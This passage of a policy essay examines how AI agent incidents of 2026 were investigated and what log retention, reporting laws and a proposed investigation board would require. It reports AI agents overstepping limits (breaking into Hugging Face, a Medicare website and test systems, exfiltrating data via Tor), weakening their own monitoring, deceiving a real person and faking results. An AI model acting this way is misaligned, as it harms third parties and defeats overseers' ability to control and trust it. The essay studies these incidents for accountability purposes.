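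The findings about the agents are probably sound in outline, because they embarrass OpenAI, and the company would likely have removed them if it had used its powers to suppress unwelcome facts about its models. The inquiry offers no such reassurance about OpenAI's own conduct, because almost none of the questions concerned it. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined Uber's staffing and supervision as well as the car's log. OpenAI approved new experiments on 7 July, two days after it began investigating the agents' misuse of the server, and the agents had a new message board within about a day. But the inquiry did not examine who approved the experiments or what they knew.

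The terms of METR's reviews vary from one contract to the next. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and redact any part of it, although it redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days later, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the missing text. A manufacturer that takes part in an NTSB investigation cannot veto the report or remove anything from it.

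These limits also affect policymakers and the public. METR's president told senators in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Much of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning in this attack comes from an inquiry whose limits OpenAI helped to set.

### The accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI

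Hugging Face published its own technical timeline of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues relied on it, and on OpenAI's account, for some details of how the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems. The victim's records are valuable because the attacker's operator doesn't control them. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show the remaining agents finding that day that their credentials no longer worked. But a victim's servers record only what reaches them, so they couldn't have shown that the agents were looking for clues about a test.

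OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports at the same time. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was not part of their task. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found one important new fact and some good plans for repairs in OpenAI's report, but thought it otherwise mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. thezvi learned much more from the outside inquiry.

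OpenAI's account covers a longer period than the outside inquiry does. At the Black Hat security conference, the company described the message boards in use since May and the break-in to its own systems after 13 July. The outside inquiry has no findings for those weeks to compare with OpenAI's version.

### When the investigator owns the logs

The UK's AISI was in a different position when agents misbehaved in one of its own cybersecurity tests that July, because it had built the test and held all the logs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring detected on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

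AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, across seven models, using automated scans and experts who read the transcripts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Because the set of runs was complete and fairly small, AISI didn't have to estimate what share of the evidence it had.

AISI could also investigate its own mistakes, whereas OpenAI's terms kept OpenAI's mistakes out of the METR inquiry. AISI had given the agents open internet access and hadn't reconsidered the risk soon enough as models became more capable. It wasn't monitoring the test as it ran, and the misconduct had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, but in other AISI runs the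 agent had the instructions it needed and broke the rules anyway. Impossible tasks therefore explain at most part of the misconduct, at least for Mythos 5.

The runs were also not fully separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. An investigator who read only a later agent's transcript might not understand where those accounts came from. AISI and GitHub have since removed the material the agent left, so future investigators will depend on the copies those two organisations kept.

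Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called Mythos 5's conduct its clearest example yet of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person. Even with complete logs, AISI couldn't say in August when the agent had understood that the person was real, which was the most difficult question. It needed experiments on the model to make progress on this, and published them in October.

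AISI was investigating itself, which is a weakness even if its report was frank. It planned to have METR review the incident, but was still discussing the scope when it published the report. Anthropic analysed the incident separately. A developer may prefer to blame the test, while a tester may prefer to blame the model, so the points on which Anthropic and AISI agree are more credible.

### Anthropic's incidents

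| | Hugging Face attack | AISI's test | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | METR and Redwood | AISI | Anthropic |
| Holder of the logs | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | All 122 runs | 481 million transcripts scanned, 9.2 million read by Claude |
| Experiments on the main model | No | Yes | Yes |

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would also look into the break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts from exercises in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

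Anthropic then widened its search, scanning 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and having Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is some evidence that the search works, because a search that missed half of such cases would have had only a 6 per cent chance of finding all four. But Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, and a different kind of incident might be harder to recognise. Claude was also reviewing the transcripts of other Claude models, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face inquiry.

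METR could test both the selection of transcripts and Claude's reading of them. It had apparently not published any findings on these incidents by early December 2026.

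## Who keeps the records, for how long, and who may see them?

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic could investigate their 2026 incidents because the agents had misbehaved in tests and the testers had kept the transcripts. Most agents, however, work for customers, who often want the provider to keep as little as possible. An investigator wants every prompt, email and tool result, since nobody knows in advance which run will go wrong. But these texts also contain medical questions, trade secrets and messages from strangers who never agreed to have an AI system read them. Users have good reason to want the texts deleted soon, because thieves, curious employees and opposing lawyers can't read what no longer exists.

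### How long providers keep conversations

In spring 2025, OpenAI's policy was to keep API outputs, the answers it sends to other companies' software, for 30 days (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). Under terms announced that August, Anthropic keeps consumer chats for 30 days, or for up to five years if the user lets it train models on them. At that time, Google's Gemini app deleted chats after 18 months unless the user chose another period. Companies revise these terms often, so an investigator has to look up the ones that applied to the product on the day of the accident.

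Some business customers have a zero-retention contract, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and answers after serving the request. Such contracts are likely to appeal to hospitals and banks, where a mistake by an agent could do great harm. The customer can still keep its own log of the text, but if it doesn't, no copy will exist.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT and API outputs that might matter to the case. The order covered chats that users had deleted and "temporary" chats that OpenAI had promised not to keep.

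According to the law firm Duane Morris's analysis, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court held that even short-lived data can be critical to questions of bias and representativeness. If people who delete their chats use ChatGPT differently from those who don't, the surviving chats are a misleading sample, a problem that would be familiar to an accident investigator. When OpenAI asked the court to reconsider, the court said it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

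OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company separately stored the data it was ordered to keep and limited access to a small legal and security team. The order didn't affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had none of their data to keep.

The two sides later negotiated an end to the order, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI could resume deleting new chats from 26 September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that it had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and continue preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details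 removed.

For more than four months, the provider kept records it had promised hundreds of millions of users it would delete, because of a lawsuit that had nothing to do with them. Since a provider can suspend deletion on that scale when it has to, holding the records of one accident should be easy by comparison. But neither kind of hold can recover records the provider has already deleted.

### What delay cost in Australia

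On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

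| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in, after a review covering billions of runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the email in a daily check |
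| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute are aware of the incident |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. The size of the search may excuse the first delay, but the second is harder to excuse because OpenAI knew by then whose server it was. The agency was also slow, since nobody read the email for almost 36 hours.

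The harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But for 83 days, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, and the agency had no reason to save its server's records from June. If the server kept logs for only a month or two, the agency would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of what the agent had read. Three other government systems may also have been compromised, and Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

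Services Australia began strengthening the website's security on 14 September, while it was still investigating. That was sensible, but a repair can overwrite the traces of a break-in, so the agency would have needed to copy the server before changing it.

### Compromises between keeping and deleting

A provider can delete the records of ordinary runs quickly and suspend deletion once somebody reports an incident. This protects most users, because few runs lead to a complaint, but it loses the records of runs whose effects people notice late. The next table applies two retention periods to three events.

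| Event | Time until discovery or report | 30-day log | Six-month log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional payment of 48,000 euros | Three weeks | Available | Available |
| Medicare breach | 83 days until OpenAI told the agency | Deleted | Available |
| The fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents | January to August | Deleted | Deleted |

The two developers still had the real transcripts because they came from internal work. A customer's log might not have survived.

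Another compromise is to keep records longer if the agent used a risky tool. A company might keep a run for a year if it called a payment service or a shell, and delete it after 30 days otherwise. This roughly matches the storage period to the possible damage, but it fails when the damage comes from the conversation itself. Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions or helped with suicide, and in such cases the chat may be the most important evidence.

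Ezell and colleagues propose publishing redacted logs and keeping the complete ones for investigators. Encryption can make this safer if the developer stores the encrypted log and an outside body holds the key, so that neither can read it alone. Readers of the redacted version would still have to trust the few people who had seen the complete one. A court could also order the log opened, just as one ordered OpenAI to keep chats that ChatGPT users had deleted.

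When investigators work on site, confidential text never leaves the developer's building. METR and Redwood worked this way at OpenAI. But outsiders can't check the investigators' conclusions against the evidence, and the investigators need permission to go back.

### What the law requires

A duty to report incidents alerts the authority, but it is of limited use to an investigator unless the company must also preserve the evidence and let the authority inspect it. Few AI laws impose all three duties.

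| Law | Duty to report | Duty to preserve | Right to inspect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Within 15 days, or sooner for the worst cases | Logs for at least six months | Authorities can request logs | Logging rules postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | Incident documents for five years, under the code | AI Office can request information and evaluate models | In force |
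| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None for incident logs | Not part of the reporting duty | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | None for incident logs | Not part of the reporting duty | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems are those for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products such as machinery. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider (Article 19) and the company using the system (Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

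Article 12 lists purposes for the log, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields the log must contain. A company could therefore record that a tool ran without saving the text that led to the call. The purchasing agent in the fictional case probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since paying suppliers isn't on the list of sensitive uses.

None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the technical standards and testing bodies that companies need were not ready.

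Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if somebody died, and within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Freshfields. The provider must also investigate the incident and cooperate with the authorities. Until it has informed them, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to the text reproduced by SpringLex. This rule comes closer to protecting an accident scene than anything in the American laws.

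However, the provider only has to inform the authorities before it alters the system. It doesn't have to wait for their permission or give them a copy. The ban applies to alterations made while investigating, so it's unclear whether it would stop a routine update that replaces the faulty version.

The amendment left Article 73's start date at 2 August 2026. But the article applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable, postpones the rules that define those systems. Article 73 will therefore probably have little effect before December 2027.

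Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and keep the documentation for at least five years. That doesn't oblige them to save every log from the day of the incident. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that a draft of the code called for a root cause analysis without specifying what information the analysis should be based on.

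Since July 2026 the AI Office has had stronger powers to demand information, evaluate models and order remedies. If a company doesn't comply, the office can fine it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day the breach continues. These powers could support an investigation, but the office is a regulator that enforces the law rather than a separate safety board.

**California and New York.** Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack under either state's law. Both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four types require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth requires all of the following:

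- the model used deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour;
- the way it happened showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A company can't always tell whether an agent was being deceptive until somebody has read the logs. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July 2026, the public didn't know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide the attack. METR and Redwood later needed the agents' transcripts to address that question. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports are supposed to produce this information, so a law shouldn't require a company to have it before reporting. They recommend that reports cover unexpected events and security failures that haven't yet hurt anyone.

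The reports contain little more than the date and a short summary. SB 53 requires developers who redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted text for five years, but this covers policies and assessments, not the record of an agent's run. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that limit what an agency can share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, because the federal officials who could act on a warning may never see it.

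Bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require reports within 72 hours, including when a developer loses control of a model but nobody is hurt. It would override the state reporting laws, but it wouldn't give investigators the power to demand documents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (the data a running system sends back), according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors.

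### Auditors under the White House Accord

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

These auditors check the companies' controls against minimum standards, which aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. They may find weaknesses before they cause an accident, but they are not investigators. The company chooses the auditor, and their contract sets what the auditor may see. The commitments are voluntary, so they give no auditor the power to subpoena a log, stop its deletion or question an unwilling engineer.

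### Candour and lawsuits

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public learned about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is fair for the Medicare breach, which the agency had missed, but slightly too strong for the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had detected and disclosed five days before OpenAI explained it.

Companies that disclose such events may be sued over them. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued the company in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and eight other states followed in October. Reuters reported on 4 December that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

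The prospect of such cases discourages candour, and so can badly designed reporting rules. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter's warning that such rules could reduce voluntary reporting and leave government and industry less informed.

Arnold and Llerena argue that while reporting is voluntary, an open company attracts more scrutiny than a secretive one. Requiring every company to report would remove that disadvantage, provided that someone can detect and punish failures to report. The European Commission tries to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But this doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in the report.

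Lawsuits have not stopped OpenAI from disclosing problems so far. Six days after the eight states sued, it disclosed the two cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring, though outsiders can't tell what else it might have published without the lawsuits. Litigation can also uncover records that a voluntary inquiry can't, because a court can order a company to produce them. The Tesla data from Key Largo was obtained this way, though only after five years.

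### Proposals for an AI investigation board

Researchers were already calling for an investigative body before the attacks of 2026. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends a safety board to look for the root causes of significant incidents. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that the Aspen Policy Academy designed for Utah, so a state could start without waiting for Congress. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that, after the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors.

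Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* summarises a more detailed proposal that Arnold and Llerena made in the Guardian in September. They want a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR. Its investigations would open only after defined triggers and be limited to the incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company didn't face several investigations at once. METR's own proposal, according to The Decoder, goes further on access by letting outside experts run the models and analyse their training data, neither of which METR could do with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

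Developers could object that a board that collected model weights, security flaws and customers' texts in one place would be an obvious target for spies. The board could instead leave this material with the developer, direct experiments on the developer's machines and keep only a hash of the evidence. It could also delay publishing a security flaw until the developer had fixed it. Some secrecy would still do harm, because other developers can't learn from a cause that the board has to leave out of its report.

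METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. Reading the transcripts for 20 inquiries of that size a year would cost $8 million, before salaries and experiments. A government could afford that, but a board couldn't examine every complaint. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. A board could investigate the worst few, leave the rest to developers and spot-check their work.

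Most people who understand these models have worked for a developer or may want to, and a board that depends on companies for expertise could become too lenient with them. The NTSB's party system limits this risk by letting company engineers help establish the facts but not analyze them. An AI board could also make its staff wait before joining a company they had investigated.

Politicians can also interfere with a board. The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks, and its members included people from industry. It had no subpoena power, and Congress had not established it by law. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies. If Congress set up an AI board by law, with its own budget and fixed terms for its members, a department couldn't close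 it on its own authority.

The NTSB already investigates crashes of automated cars, and police, attorneys general and cybersecurity agencies may all have an interest in a break-in by an AI agent. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a new board could leave cars to the NTSB and have priority in investigating incidents that no existing board covers.

The NTSB can lose its priority in an investigation when the authorities suspect a crime. Breaking into a computer is usually a crime when a person does it, and Hugging Face reported the attack on it to law enforcement. If Congress copied the NTSB's rule, an AI board might lose priority in the cases that led people to propose creating it. The law would need to guarantee the board its own copy of the logs even when the FBI leads the investigation.
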